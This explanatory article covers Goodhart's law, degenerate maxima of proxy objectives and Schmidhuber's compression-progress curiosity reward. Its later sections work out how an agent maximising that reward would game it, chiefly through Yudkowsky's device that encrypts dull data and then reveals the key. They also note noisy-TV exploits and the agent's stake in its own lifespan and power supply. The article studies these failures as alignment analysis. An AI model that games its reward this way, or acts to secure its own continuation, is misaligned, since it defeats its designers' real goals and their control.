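# Why maximising a simple objective goes wrong: compression, unforeseen maxima and Goodhart's law

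## Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

In economics, decision theory and artificial intelligence, an objective (or utility function) is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Maximising an objective means choosing the option whose outcome has the highest number. Few people can write down everything they care about in this form, so governments, firms and engineers usually maximise a stand-in that they can measure, such as exam results in place of learning, or the growth of the money supply in place of stable prices. A stand-in can look excellent because the best-scoring options people have in mind are good, but the best-scoring option of all may still be worthless or harmful. People disagree about how general this failure is, especially for AI systems, which can search through far more options than a person can. A leading example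 is compression progress, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed as the drive behind both science and art.

The *true value*, written V, is what the designer cares about, whether or not anyone can put it into a formula. The *proxy*, written U, is the measurable or specifiable objective that somebody optimises in place of V. The *option set* contains all the actions or plans the optimiser can choose among, including those nobody has thought of. Most of the difficulty comes from these unforeseen options, because a designer tests a proxy against a list of options that is nearly always a tiny part of the set.

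### Three things people call "the maximum"

Suppose a ruler wants a prosperous country (V) and measures prosperity by the weight of gold it holds (U). Gold pays for roads and grain, so a country that acquires more is usually better off.

Suppose the ruler's advisers list some options: open a mine, sell wool abroad for bullion, or raid a neighbour. The one that brings in the most gold is the best option *considered*. The ruler could instead adjust present policy a little at a time, perhaps by sending a few more men down the mines, until no small change brings in any more gold. The resulting policy is the best option *nearby*, which mathematicians call a local maximum. A walker in fog who always steps uphill will likewise reach the top of a hill, but it may be a low one.

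The *global maximum* is the highest-scoring option in the whole set. If the set includes a way of turning other matter into gold, the top-scoring plan is to convert the whole country, including its fields, rivers and people. This would produce the most gold the country can contain, but leave nobody to be prosperous.

People who say that maximising gold would be a good thing are normally thinking of the wool trade. They may be right about the wool trade, and this tells them nothing about the global maximum. A little notation shows why. Write C for the options considered and O for the full option set. Since O contains everything in C,

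max U over O ≥ max U over C.

Adding options can raise the best available score on the proxy U, but never lower it. If a new option overtakes the old winner on U, its V may be higher or lower, possibly disastrously low.

A *degenerate maximum* is a global maximum of the proxy that has little or none of the true value. An *unforeseen maximum* is a higher-scoring option that the designer did not consider and would not want. The solid-gold country is degenerate but easy to foresee, so it is a good teaching example but a poor guide to how hard the problem is in practice. How close a process gets to such an option depends on its *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly it selects for high proxy scores. A rough measure of this pressure is the number of options the process compares, so a committee choosing among five plans exerts very little.

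### Where Goodhart's law comes from

The problem of U and V diverging is usually called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England in the 1970s. Central banks were then starting to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Economists can measure this quantity in several ways, depending on which bank deposits they include, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart concedes in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed them anyway, but he found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed worst for exactly the measures that the central banks had chosen.

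In 1970 Goodhart helped to estimate equations for the British public's demand for money, and they looked stable. The Bank of England relied on them in arguing for an end to direct limits on lending, but within a couple of years the equation for broad money had failed. Goodhart largely blamed the new regime itself. Banks now competed so fiercely for deposits that some well-placed customers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money back in a bank. This increases the measured money supply without any increase in spending.

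Goodhart coined the law in a paper on the British experience of monetary management, given at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference volume in 1976, identifies the paper as the first reference to the law. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". He has described this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, not deeper analysis. He compares it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy stop holding. Goodhart thinks his own law covers slightly more ground, because the authorities have an incentive too. Once they have announced a target, they want to be seen to hit it and may ignore manipulation of the figures.

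The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, and Goodhart credits her with it. His own remark, made some twenty years earlier, was about monetary statistics. Strathern was writing about audit in British universities, in her 1997 article *'Improving ratings'*. She argued that the more everybody expects students to get an upper-second-class degree, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Hoskin (1996) had already opened *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, a chapter on accounting and management, by giving Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge mathematician who traced the wording, describes Strathern as following Hoskin.

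The social scientist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law independently, and possibly earlier. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) in Hungary in May 1974, more than a year before the Sydney conference. His law is that the more a society relies on a numerical indicator for its decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. The claim about distorting the activity goes beyond Goodhart's law. One of Campbell's examples, which *Campbell's Law* repeats, is a police force whose superiors judge it by the proportion of crimes it solves. Officers fail to record complaints, or hold them back until they have a culprit. They also press suspects to confess to crimes they did not commit in return for lighter treatment, since every confession counts as a solved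 case. These practices make the statistic useless and the policing worse.

All of this concerns people responding to incentives, and the usual complaint is that a number has stopped being informative. The claim that a proxy's global maximum is worthless is much stronger. An exam can become much worse at distinguishing between students while its top scorers are still capable. Getting from the folk law to the stronger claim requires an account of how U and V diverge.

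### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The standard account is *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which expands an earlier list by Garrabrant. It defines a Goodhart effect as one where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

**Regressional.** A firm hires whoever scores highest on a test. The score is partly ability and partly luck on the day, so U = V + X, where X is noise. Whoever comes top of a large field probably has a good deal of both. If ability and luck are independent and normally distributed, and one measures everything from the average, then the expected ability of a candidate with score u is

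E[V | U = u] = u × σ²_V / (σ²_V + σ²_X),

where σ²_V and σ²_X are the variances of ability and luck. When the two variances are equal, a candidate 20 points above average on the test is on average only 10 points above average in ability. The employer will be disappointed, an effect that decision theorists know as the optimizer's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this mechanism as the most basic of the four and as unavoidable, since any inexact measure produces it. It is also fairly mild. Under these assumptions expected ability still goes up with the score, and the top scorer is still the best person to hire.

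**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when pushing a proxy to an extreme value creates conditions quite unlike those in which it tracked the goal. For example, a gardener notices that tomato plants that get more water give more fruit, and concludes that water is a good proxy for the harvest. This is true within the ordinary range of watering, but fifty times as much water would flood the bed and ruin the harvest.

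Such a proxy can perform well before it fails. Suppose the true relationship is V = U − U²/100. A gardener who has only tried values of U from 0 to 10 will see V follow U almost exactly: at U = 5 the harvest is 4.75, and at U = 10 it is 9. "More is better" fits these observations and stays true up to U = 50, where V peaks at 25. Beyond that, each increase in U lowers V, which is back to zero at U = 100 and reaches −200 at U = 200. Nothing in the gardener's data would give cause for alarm. Whether the proxy leads to a decent harvest or a ruined one depends on how far the option set extends and how hard somebody searches it.

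Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this. In one, the designer's model is too simple, as when a straight line fits the observed range because the nonlinear terms are small there. In the other, the designer has learned the correct relationship for the observed range, but a different one holds outside it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit, so the relationship between measured wind and storm damage changes at the top of the scale.

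The **causal** form of Goodhart's law arises when somebody intervenes on the proxy. Suppose a teacher wants pupils to learn, sees that pupils who have learned more get higher marks, and raises everybody's marks. No one learns anything as a result. Marks were evidence of learning because learning produced them, and now the teacher has raised them directly. A university that only *selects* applicants with high marks avoids this particular problem, because it doesn't change the marks. The problem can arise even when the person intervening has understood the situation correctly. A planner may have an accurate model of where the wind blows strongest, and still find that building many windmills there has changed the wind.

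**Adversarial.** A second party with its own goals causes the damage. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect the bounty, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. Campbell's police officers and the borrowers who paid their loans straight back into the bank are also adversarial cases.

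Degenerate global maxima are mainly examples of the extremal kind of Goodhart effect. In the hiring example, well-behaved noise makes the winner less good than it looks, but not worthless. Adversaries can ruin a proxy, but the solid-gold country example doesn't involve one. It requires only a set of options large enough to include conditions where gold is no longer associated with prosperity, and a search strong enough to find them. The boundary between the extremal and causal kinds is blurred. An optimiser that can write any figure into the record gets a very high score by tampering with the measurement, and it also leaves the range in which the record is informative. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that how much any of these effects matters depends on how powerful the optimisation is, and they think the subject is especially critical for AI for that reason.

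### Code length and Kolmogorov complexity

Schmidhuber's proxy is a count of bits, defined using two ideas from computer science. A compressor is a program that rewrites data in a shorter form from which a matching program can restore the original exactly. The *code length* of data is the number of bits a given compressor uses to store it.

A million zeros take up a million bits when written out in full, but the instruction "write 0 a million times" produces the same sequence and takes up only a few hundred. A million flips of a fair coin, recorded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, also take up a million bits, but there is almost certainly no way to store them that is much shorter than listing them.

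There are 2ⁿ sequences of n bits, and each code can stand for only one of them. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ codes are more than ten bits shorter than the original, so any compressor can save more than ten bits on fewer than one sequence in a thousand. Compressors are useful because the files people keep, such as text, music and photographs, are full of regularities that most sequences lack.

Code length depends on the compressor as well as on the data. The binary digits of π look like coin flips, and an ordinary file-compression program, which hunts for repeated stretches and for symbols that turn up unusually often, will save next to nothing on the first million of them. Yet a short program can calculate all million. To get a number that does not depend on the limits of any particular compressor, mathematicians use *Kolmogorov complexity*, after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov: the length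 of the shortest program that outputs the data. In symbols,

K(x) = min { |p| : L(p) = x },

where L is some fixed general-purpose programming language, L(p) is what program p outputs when it runs, and |p| is the length of p in bits. Switching to another language changes K by at most a constant that is the same for all data, so for long sequences the choice hardly matters. K is tiny for the million zeros, small for the digits of π and, almost certainly, close to a million for the coin flips.

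No program can calculate K for arbitrary data, which is a serious practical drawback. Finding a short program for a sequence shows that K is at most that program's length, but there is no general method for ruling out a shorter one. The code length from a real compressor, plus a fixed allowance for the decompressing program, is therefore at least K and often much larger. Improving the compressor can reduce the code length for the same data, and the number of bits saved is compression progress.

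## Compression progress as a single goal for an intelligent system

A scientist who discovers a law of nature can describe old observations more briefly. Schmidhuber (2008) bases a theory of curiosity on this fact in *Driven by Compression Progress*. He argues that data interest an observer only while the observer is still learning to compress them, and that a drive to make this learning as fast as possible explains the behaviour of infants, mathematicians, composers and comedians. If he is right, a designer could give a machine one short formula to maximise and get science and art as by-products.

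He values compression because it helps with prediction, which any system with goals needs. A short description of the past normally exploits a regularity, and a regularity in the past usually helps to predict the future. Compression and prediction are nearly the same skill. Anybody who can predict most of a sequence correctly can store it by recording only the items they got wrong and where those items occur.

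An ideal learner that sought only outside rewards would find out for itself whether exploring helped it get them. Schmidhuber wants to build curiosity in anyway, because real machines have limited computing time and outside rewards may be very rare. A robot rewarded only for finding its way out of a large building has nothing to learn from until it gets out, perhaps by luck. If it is also rewarded for each discovery about the corridors, it can learn from those rewards while it is still inside.

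### The dark room and the noisy screen

Rewarding an agent for having compressible experience is one way to get it to compress that experience, but the agent's best policy is then to stay in a dark room. Its camera would record the same image forever, and a few bits could describe the whole recording.

The opposite approach is to reward surprise, so that the agent seeks out things it cannot predict. In Claude Shannon's information theory, an event of probability q carries −log₂ q bits of information, so less probable events carry more. By this measure, an agent would do best to watch a screen of white noise, because every frame is new and studying earlier frames doesn't help to predict the next one.

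Schmidhuber calls both experiences boring, because neither leaves the observer anything to learn. He proposes to reward the *change* in code length. Suppose a camera delivers one bit a second for a million seconds, and the agent's compressor starts out able to recognise only an unchanging picture. The figures would look roughly like this:

| What the camera sees | Bits needed before learning | Bits needed after learning | Compression progress |
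|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| White noise | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| A pattern of 1,000 random bits, repeated 1,000 times | 1,000,000 | 1,100 | 998,900 |

An agent that wants short codes will choose darkness, and one that wants lasting surprise will choose the noise. Only an agent that wants compression progress will choose the pattern, and it will lose interest once it has learned the pattern. Schmidhuber distinguishes beauty from interest. For a given observer, the most beautiful of several comparable things is the one with the shortest description, while a thing's interest is the rate at which it is becoming more beautiful. A face or a proof can therefore still be beautiful when it is no longer interesting.

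An agent rewarded for finding compressible data can get the highest reward by staying in the dark, and one rewarded for surprise can get it by watching white noise. The second problem affected a system Schmidhuber described in 1990, which rewarded itself in proportion to its prediction errors on the assumption that a large error meant room for improvement. In 1991 he pointed out that this assumption fails for noise and for anything too hard for the predictor to learn, because the agent can keep collecting reward for errors it will never reduce. His 1991 system instead rewarded the agent for changes in the predictor, and a second network learned to forecast how large those changes would be.

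### Four steps and a formula

The 2008 version of the scheme has four steps.

1. The agent stores everything it senses and does, including its rewards. Schmidhuber thinks this is realistic even for a person. If half of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses stored six bits each, they could hold a lifetime of three billion seconds at 100,000 bits a second, which he compares to a film of reasonable resolution.
2. It spends part of its computing time on a program, such as a neural network, that learns to store this history in fewer bits.
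3. Whenever the program improves, the agent gets a reward in proportion to the number of bits saved.
4. The agent chooses the actions that it expects to bring in the most reward in future. It does this by reinforcement learning, a method of training in which behaviour that scores well earns a reward and becomes more likely.

In symbols, the reward at time t + 1 is

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t+1), h),

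where h is the whole history up to time t + 1, p(t) is the compressor before its latest improvement, p(t+1) is the compressor afterwards, and C(p, h) is the number of bits it takes to reproduce h with compressor p. The count covers the entire program that reproduces the history, so an agent cannot cheat by moving data out of the compressed file and into the compressor. Schmidhuber also gives a version that charges for running time, in which halving the time is worth one bit.

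The two compressors must be compared on the same history. Suppose yesterday's compressor needed 800 bits to store yesterday's history and would need 870 for today's longer one. If today's compressor stores today's history in 850 bits, the agent has learned something and earns a reward of 20 bits. Comparing 850 with 800 would wrongly suggest that the agent had got worse.

The formula also forces the agent to explore. If the history never grew, the rewards from a series of compressors p₀, p₁, …, pₙ would add up to

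[C(p₀, h) − C(p₁, h)] + [C(p₁, h) − C(p₂, h)] + … = C(p₀, h) − C(pₙ, h),

because everything in the middle cancels. No program for h can be shorter than its Kolmogorov complexity K(h), so there is a limit to what an agent can earn by studying old records. To keep earning, it needs new data that it cannot yet compress but can learn to compress. With new data coming in, the terms no longer cancel and this limit disappears.

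Schmidhuber leaves open which compressor and learning algorithm to use, but he wants the agent always to take the action with the highest expected sum of future curiosity rewards. His standard is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and cannot run on any real computer. He also discusses his own Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of its code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite serves its objective. He stresses that such a rewrite is globally optimal, so the machine cannot get stuck at a local maximum. This is about as much optimisation pressure as anyone has been able to define, so it matters a good deal what lies at the formula's global maximum.

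### Gravity, a joke and a piece of music

Newton's law of gravity is Schmidhuber's main example of a discovery, by which he means unusually large compression progress. Suppose an agent has filmed 1,000 falling apples and recorded 50 heights for each, at ten bits a height. A plain list of these heights takes 500,000 bits. Once the agent works out the law of gravity, it can calculate an apple's whole fall from the starting height and speed. If those take 20 bits per apple and the law takes 1,000 bits to write down, the record shrinks to 21,000 bits, plus small corrections for measurement errors. The agent earns about 479,000 bits of reward.

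It earns them only once. The next apple brings no reward, because the old compressor and the new one both contain the law. Physicists got a further reward from Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explained observations that deviated from Newton's predictions. A Newtonian compressor had to store those observations one by one as exceptions.

Jokes offer compression progress on a smaller scale. Schmidhuber proposes that a comedian combines familiar things so that a link the listener had not noticed lets them describe the combination in fewer bits than the separate parts. He opened a 2009 talk about the theory with a joke, summarised in a live blog in The New Atlantis (2009). Three prisoners facing execution are each allowed a last wish. The second, a German, wants to give a speech. The third, an Englishman, wants to be executed before the German. Until the last line, the listener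 has to remember the speech as a separate fact. After it, one thought (the speech will be unbearable) accounts for both wishes. On this theory, the laugh comes from noticing the link, which would explain why the joke is less funny the second time.

With music, the reward depends on what the listener has already heard. A song that somebody has just heard ten times offers no compression progress, because it has become predictable. A piece in a completely unfamiliar style offers none either, because it sounds like noise and the listener cannot learn its structure quickly. The best choice is a song with some unexpected harmonies and enough familiar material for the listener to spot a new regularity. Schmidhuber thinks this is why Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop, and why people who have studied its rules tend to like it more. His theory does not need the ideal ratio of order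 to complexity that earlier theorists of aesthetics looked for in the work itself.

His evidence that people work like this is thin, and he calls it anecdotal. He noticed an idiotic grin on his own face in the mirror whenever he got better at juggling three balls, and his small daughter grinned the same way when she first managed to stand. He proposes a more rigorous test in which people predict sequences with hidden patterns and report how rewarding they find it. Their pleasure should peak when their predictions are improving fastest and vanish when they can't improve further. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), a paper on curiosity in artificial agents, cites neuroscience findings from 2021 that people naturally monitor their own learning progress when they explore. The findings support one part of the theory, but are far from showing that art and science are by-products of a single drive.

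### The paper and the 2009 talk

In the 2008 paper Schmidhuber treats curiosity as a supplement to other goals. He grants that the real purpose of many systems is to solve problems that somebody else has set, so he splits the agent's reward into an external part and a curiosity part, and suggests that one could simply add the two. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with the external tasks. He acknowledges that this is an assumption and that it ignores the possibility that curiosity may be harmful, a caveat he repeats in the appendix. He then concentrates on the case in which the external reward is always zero, and defines the best possible behaviour for an agent motivated only by curiosity. He analyses compression progress as a sole objective without making any moral claim for it or recommending that anybody build a powerful machine with no other goal.

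The moral claim comes from *Unforeseen maximum*, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a talk Schmidhuber gave on 3 October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference in New York about the future of AI. According to Yudkowsky, Schmidhuber proposed the gain in compression of sensory data over time as the "best and most moral utility function for an AI", and gave science and art as examples of what it would motivate. Yudkowsky objected during questions that the AI would instead build devices to encrypt dull data and then reveal the key.

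The live blog in The New Atlantis confirms much of the rest. It reports Schmidhuber explaining that the change in the number of bits is what matters, describing a robot bored in a dark room, and praising caricaturists for finding the essence of a famous face. He claimed that one of them could draw President Obama in five lines. The blog mentions neither a moral goal for AI nor the exchange with Yudkowsky. This is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's version, since the blogger was typing during the talk and could easily have missed a remark or stopped before the questions. Yudkowsky was present, but he was a party to the argument. The New Atlantis reported in November 2009 that a video was online, which could settle at least what Schmidhuber said on stage. Schmidhuber has certainly wanted to build machines of this kind. The introduction to *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* describes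 him as a researcher who wants to build an optimal scientist and then retire.

Reactions to the theory varied. An attendee who wrote about the Summit for Discover called the talk probably their favourite. The New Atlantis blogger found it thought-provoking but wrong about art, and asked where the compression was in Jackson Pollock's painting *Autumn Rhythm*. Fractals may explain its appeal, but people enjoy the painting, not the equations. Schmidhuber could fairly reply that the pleasure comes from discovering a pattern while looking, and that someone who starts from the equations has nothing left to discover. The blogger also objected that finding the essence of things is only one part of intelligence, creativity and humour. This is harder to answer, because an objective that rewards only that part gives no weight to the others.

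Who is right about the talk makes little difference to what lies at the maximum. If a designer made compression progress an AI's only goal, the AI would look for whatever scores highest on the formula, whether or not Schmidhuber had recommended that goal.

### Curiosity rewards in practice

The best-known experiments on curiosity rewards tested the 1990 idea of rewarding prediction error. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put an agent in a virtual maze and rewarded it for failing to predict the consequences of its own actions. When they added a television and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel, the agent learned to reach the goal much more slowly. Researchers now call this the noisy TV problem, which Schmidhuber had illustrated with a white-noise screen.

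Rewarding an agent for learning rather than for prediction error should avoid the problem, since watching noise doesn't make the agent any better at predicting it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* introduces such a reward, called Learning Progress Monitoring. Its introduction describes reliable exploration in the presence of noisy TVs as an open problem, more than thirty years after Schmidhuber first raised it. The principle is simple, but an agent has to estimate its own progress and can get the estimate wrong.

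Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) avoid that practical difficulty in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* by working out mathematically what an agent would do if it maximised a curiosity reward perfectly. They derive the best policies for several such rewards without training any agents. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When the machine starts up, the agent can either inspect it or play with its display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but permanently switches off the display. The display shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. If the agent plays with it, it loses the chance to inspect the machine. It can still hear the alarm, but until the alarm rings, the agent cannot tell whether it will ring later or never.

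A reward for surprise favours playing. The startup carries two bits of surprise either way. After that, each turn brings one more bit if the display works, because a fair coin decides the colour, and none if the display is dead. Viteri and colleagues prove that all the best policies under this reward skip the inspection, at any discount rate for future rewards. An agent rewarded for rarely seen observations also skips the inspection if it plans at least 64 steps ahead.

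Rewards for learning do better here, since the agent learns nothing from the display. Viteri and colleagues examine four that reward the agent for changing its beliefs, and with discounting all four favour inspection. But two of the four fail in another example, where the goal is to learn the results of four coin flips. One option reveals all four at once, and another reveals only three, one at a time. The agent starts by giving each of the 16 possible combinations a probability of 1/16. Suppose the reward is the total change in these probabilities. Learning everything at once takes one combination from 1/16 to 1 and the other 15 from 1/16 to 0, which earns 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875. Learning a single flip rules out half of the remaining combinations and doubles the probability of the rest, which earns 1. Three flips in a row therefore earn 3, so the agent gets more reward for learning less.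 A reward measured in bits of information avoids this problem, because the first option earns four bits and the second earns three.

Viteri and colleagues find a weakness in compression progress, which is also a count of bits. Suppose an agent has two buttons, each of which shows a 0 or a 1. One reveals a hidden fact about the world, and the other shows the result of a coin flip. The digit shown after the first press then repeats forever. A compressor that isn't told which button is which receives only a list of presses and a repeated digit, so it cannot distinguish the fact from the coin flip. Viteri and colleagues prove that for at least one way of wiring the buttons, some policy with the highest possible compression progress presses the coin button and never learns the fact.

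The result is narrow. It assumes an ideal compressor with unlimited computing time, it shows only that one of the best policies is bad, and it may not hold if the compressor has information about which worlds are possible. The failure is also mild, because the agent only wastes time. Still, the result shows that an agent can be perfectly good at compressing its own history without learning what there is to know about the world. Viteri and colleagues construct a score that rises with every genuine improvement in exploration, but no general algorithm can calculate it. Similar but simpler objectives gave mixed results. In 22 small planning problems, one of them beat an established measure of learning 18 times, tied twice and lost twice, but there were no wins on an earlier benchmark.

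Even with a perfect measure of compression progress, an agent finds out how many bits it can save only after doing the work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, try to predict the savings in advance. They have in mind AI systems that improve themselves by generating their own data and tasks and learning from them. Such a system has to run without people filtering the material, so it needs some way to decide what is worth its effort.

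They imagine a compressor that tries longer and longer models of the same data. A breakthrough occurs when a longer model saves more bits than it adds. If the compressor has tried models of up to t bits, and the last breakthrough came at m bits, then they show that the chance of another is roughly

2^−(t − m),

leaving aside a factor that depends on the length of the data. Ten more bits without a breakthrough make another one about a thousand times less likely. The size and number of past breakthroughs hardly matter compared with how recent the last one was, although practical methods often go by size. All this assumes that the data come from a source like random typing or randomly chosen programs. If programs that take a long time to run are also improbable, then the expected further progress is close to zero.

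Herrmann and Schmidhuber report that experiments in three very simple computing systems confirm these trends. But in the proofs, they measure computing time on a scale that grows faster than any computable function, and they acknowledge that most of the running times are physically impossible.

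## What would actually maximise compression progress

The device in Yudkowsky's objection generates a secret key, uses it to encrypt a long stream of ones, and shows the AI the result, then the key. The encrypted stream looks random until the AI gets the key, which lets it compress the stream as a row of ones. The AI therefore earns a very large reward for learning almost nothing. Yudkowsky repeated the example in a 2016 talk at Stanford. The transcript is *AI Alignment*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

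### A hundred million bits and one key

A typical cipher stretches a short key into a long sequence of random-looking bits, then flips each bit of the message wherever the sequence has a 1. Anybody with the key can regenerate the sequence and flip the bits back. If the message is all ones, the output looks as random as the sequence. Programmers already encrypt predictable data to get randomness. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how JAX, a machine learning library, makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a random seed as the key.

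Suppose the agent's senses deliver 100,000 bits a second, Schmidhuber's figure for a person. After watching the device for 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, the agent has 100 million random-looking bits and can only store them in full. The device then displays a 256-bit key in less than three milliseconds. The agent can now replace the whole recording with an instruction to run the cipher on 100 million ones, using this key. If the cipher takes 5,000 bits to write down, the code length falls to about 5,300 bits, and the agent's reward is about 99,995,000 bits.

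The agent gained 479,000 bits from the 1,000 falling apples, about 200 times less, and only once. But the device can pick a new key and start again. The second round yields slightly more than the first, because the agent already has the cipher program and needs only another 256 bits for the new key.

Yudkowsky has the device generate its own random secrets because the key can't come from the agent. The agent's history includes its own actions, so if the agent had chosen the key, a good compressor could use it from the start. Guessing the key is hopeless, since there are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possibilities.

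### Why little else could score higher

So far we have seen only that the device yields more reward than some apples. With a little algebra, we can use the formula to add up the reward over the agent's whole life, which shows that almost nothing could yield much more than the device.

Write C(p(t), h(t)) for the code length of the history at time t with the compressor the agent has at that time. In Schmidhuber's plain sum of rewards over a lifetime of T steps, the terms cancel as they do for a fixed history, except for what each new batch of data costs to store with the compressor the agent has when the batch arrives. Call this the arrival cost:

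a(t+1) = C(p(t), h(t+1)) − C(p(t), h(t)).

The lifetime sum is then

total reward = C(p(0), h(0)) + [a(1) + a(2) + … + a(T)] − C(p(T), h(T)).

In words, the agent's total reward is its starting code length, plus the bits needed to encode each observation when it arrives, minus its final code length. The starting code length is small for an agent with no history. The ideal data therefore take many bits to encode when they arrive and few by the end. Neither a dark room nor white noise fits this description, because the dark room takes too few bits on arrival and the noise still takes many at the end.

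This sum has an upper limit. A camera that delivers 100,000 bits a second can add at most about 100,000 bits a second to the arrival cost, because the compressor can always copy the input unchanged, and the final code length cannot go below zero. Over a human lifetime, which Schmidhuber puts at three billion seconds, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁴ bits. An agent that spent its whole life watching an encrypted stream of 1s, with a new key every 1,000 seconds, would need three million keys. These take up 768 million bits, so the agent would fall short of the limit by less than three parts in a million.

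Science yields much less compression progress. A physicist's eyes mostly take in walls, desks and colleagues, which already take few bits to encode, along with a lot of visual noise that no theory will ever compress. Even a simple pattern yields little reward to a good learner, because a good learner spots it early. The pattern of 1,000 random bits repeated 1,000 times gave a reward of nearly a million bits to an agent that spotted the repetition only at the end. An agent that spotted it after three rounds would have used about 3,000 bits to encode those rounds and almost none afterwards, so its reward would be only about 2,000 bits. Encryption keeps the reward high by making such early learning impossible.

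An agent this close to the ceiling can still raise its score by getting more sensors or living longer. Schmidhuber points out that his objective includes the agent's expected remaining lifespan, which the agent may be able to extend. The agent would therefore have a reason to care what people did with its electricity supply, even though it had no interest in anything outside its device for its own sake.

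The derivation makes several assumptions:

- The agent has no other goal. If a designer adds an external reward, the outcome depends on whether that reward is large enough to compete with 100,000 bits a second.
- Early and late rewards count equally. An impatient agent would want its keys sooner, but this costs little. Even with a new key every second, it would lose only about a quarter of one per cent.
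- The compressor never does worse than copying. Without this assumption the ceiling is higher, and confident mistakes become profitable. A predictor that gave the bit that arrives a probability of 1/1,024 would need ten bits to record it, and could earn most of them back by correcting itself later.
- The agent can get hold of such a device, and nobody stops it.
- The agent cannot break the cipher, but can use the key once it has it.

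### Compressors that are too good or too weak

The last assumption is the most delicate. Steve Rayhawk raised nearly the same objection as Yudkowsky in 2009, and *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) worked out when the objection succeeds. In Rayhawk's version, a pseudorandom number generator (a program that stretches a short random seed into a long random-looking sequence) produces 2ⁿ bits from a seed of n bits. The agent first stores the sequence in full, then looks up the seed, after which it needs only about n bits to store the same sequence. By increasing n, it can make the reward as large as it likes.

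Looks shows that the reward disappears if the agent counts only the length of its program and lets programs run for any amount of time. Before seeing the seed, the agent can store the first stretch of the sequence with an instruction to try every possible seed until one reproduces that stretch, then continue from there. This program is about as short as one that contains the seed, though it might take longer than the age of the universe to run.

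Counting running time does not bring the large reward back. If halving the time counts as saving one bit, Looks finds that the seed saves at most about log n bits, partly because Rayhawk's sequence is so long that writing it out takes nearly as long as trying all the seeds. The example with a 256-bit key and 100 million bits is a fairer test. Trying 2²⁵⁶ keys adds at least 256 bits to the total, and writing out 100 million bits adds about 27, so the key is worth roughly 230 bits, which is still tiny compared with 100 million.

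An ideal compressor would therefore earn no reward from the device, because it would already have the short program for the encrypted stream. But it would earn no reward from anything else either. It would have the shortest program for the falling apples before anyone told it about gravity, so it could never improve. Schmidhuber explicitly sets this case aside and assumes a compressor with limited computing power. His agent has to run the old compressor on its history to measure how well it does, and it could never finish if that compressor were the program that tries every key. Looks concludes that the objection applies to exactly the agents the theory is meant for.

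For those agents, the encrypted stream is as good as random. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) uses the file-compression program gzip to explain why. Gzip cannot shorten most random sequences, so it cannot shorten most pseudorandom ones either. If it could, it would be a quick test for telling the two apart, and by definition no quick test can do that for a good generator. Finzi and colleagues prove a more general result about observers whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. To such an observer, n bits from a good generator contain very nearly n bits of unpredictable information, even though a short seed and a short, fast program produce them all. Nobody has proved that good generators exist, but modern cryptography rests on the conjecture that they do.

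A compressor can also be too weak. A neural network that learns by small adjustments would probably gain nothing from seeing the key, because it would first need to represent the entire cipher. Similarly, an ordinary file-compression program can't compress the digits of π much. The device works on compressors that can run a cipher but not break it. An agent with a weaker compressor would have to look for easier puzzles that its compressor solves eventually but not too soon.

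Herrmann and Schmidhuber's recent account of what makes something interesting doesn't exclude the device. They distinguish data that are random relative to what a system already knows, data with regularities of their own, and data that unlock a shorter description of what the system has already stored. They call the last kind interesting in context. The key is an extreme example, since its 256 bits unlock a shorter description of 100 million. Under their rule, breakthroughs become less likely the longer the wait, so an inexperienced agent would give up on the encrypted stream before the key arrived. But they also expect a more mature system to learn what particular kinds of data tend to do, and an agent that had seen a few keys would expect another.

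### Forgetting and relearning

An agent gains no net reward by forgetting something and relearning it if the history stays the same. An agent that forgets the law of gravity loses 479,000 bits of reward, because its record of the apples becomes that much longer, and it gets them back when it relearns the law.

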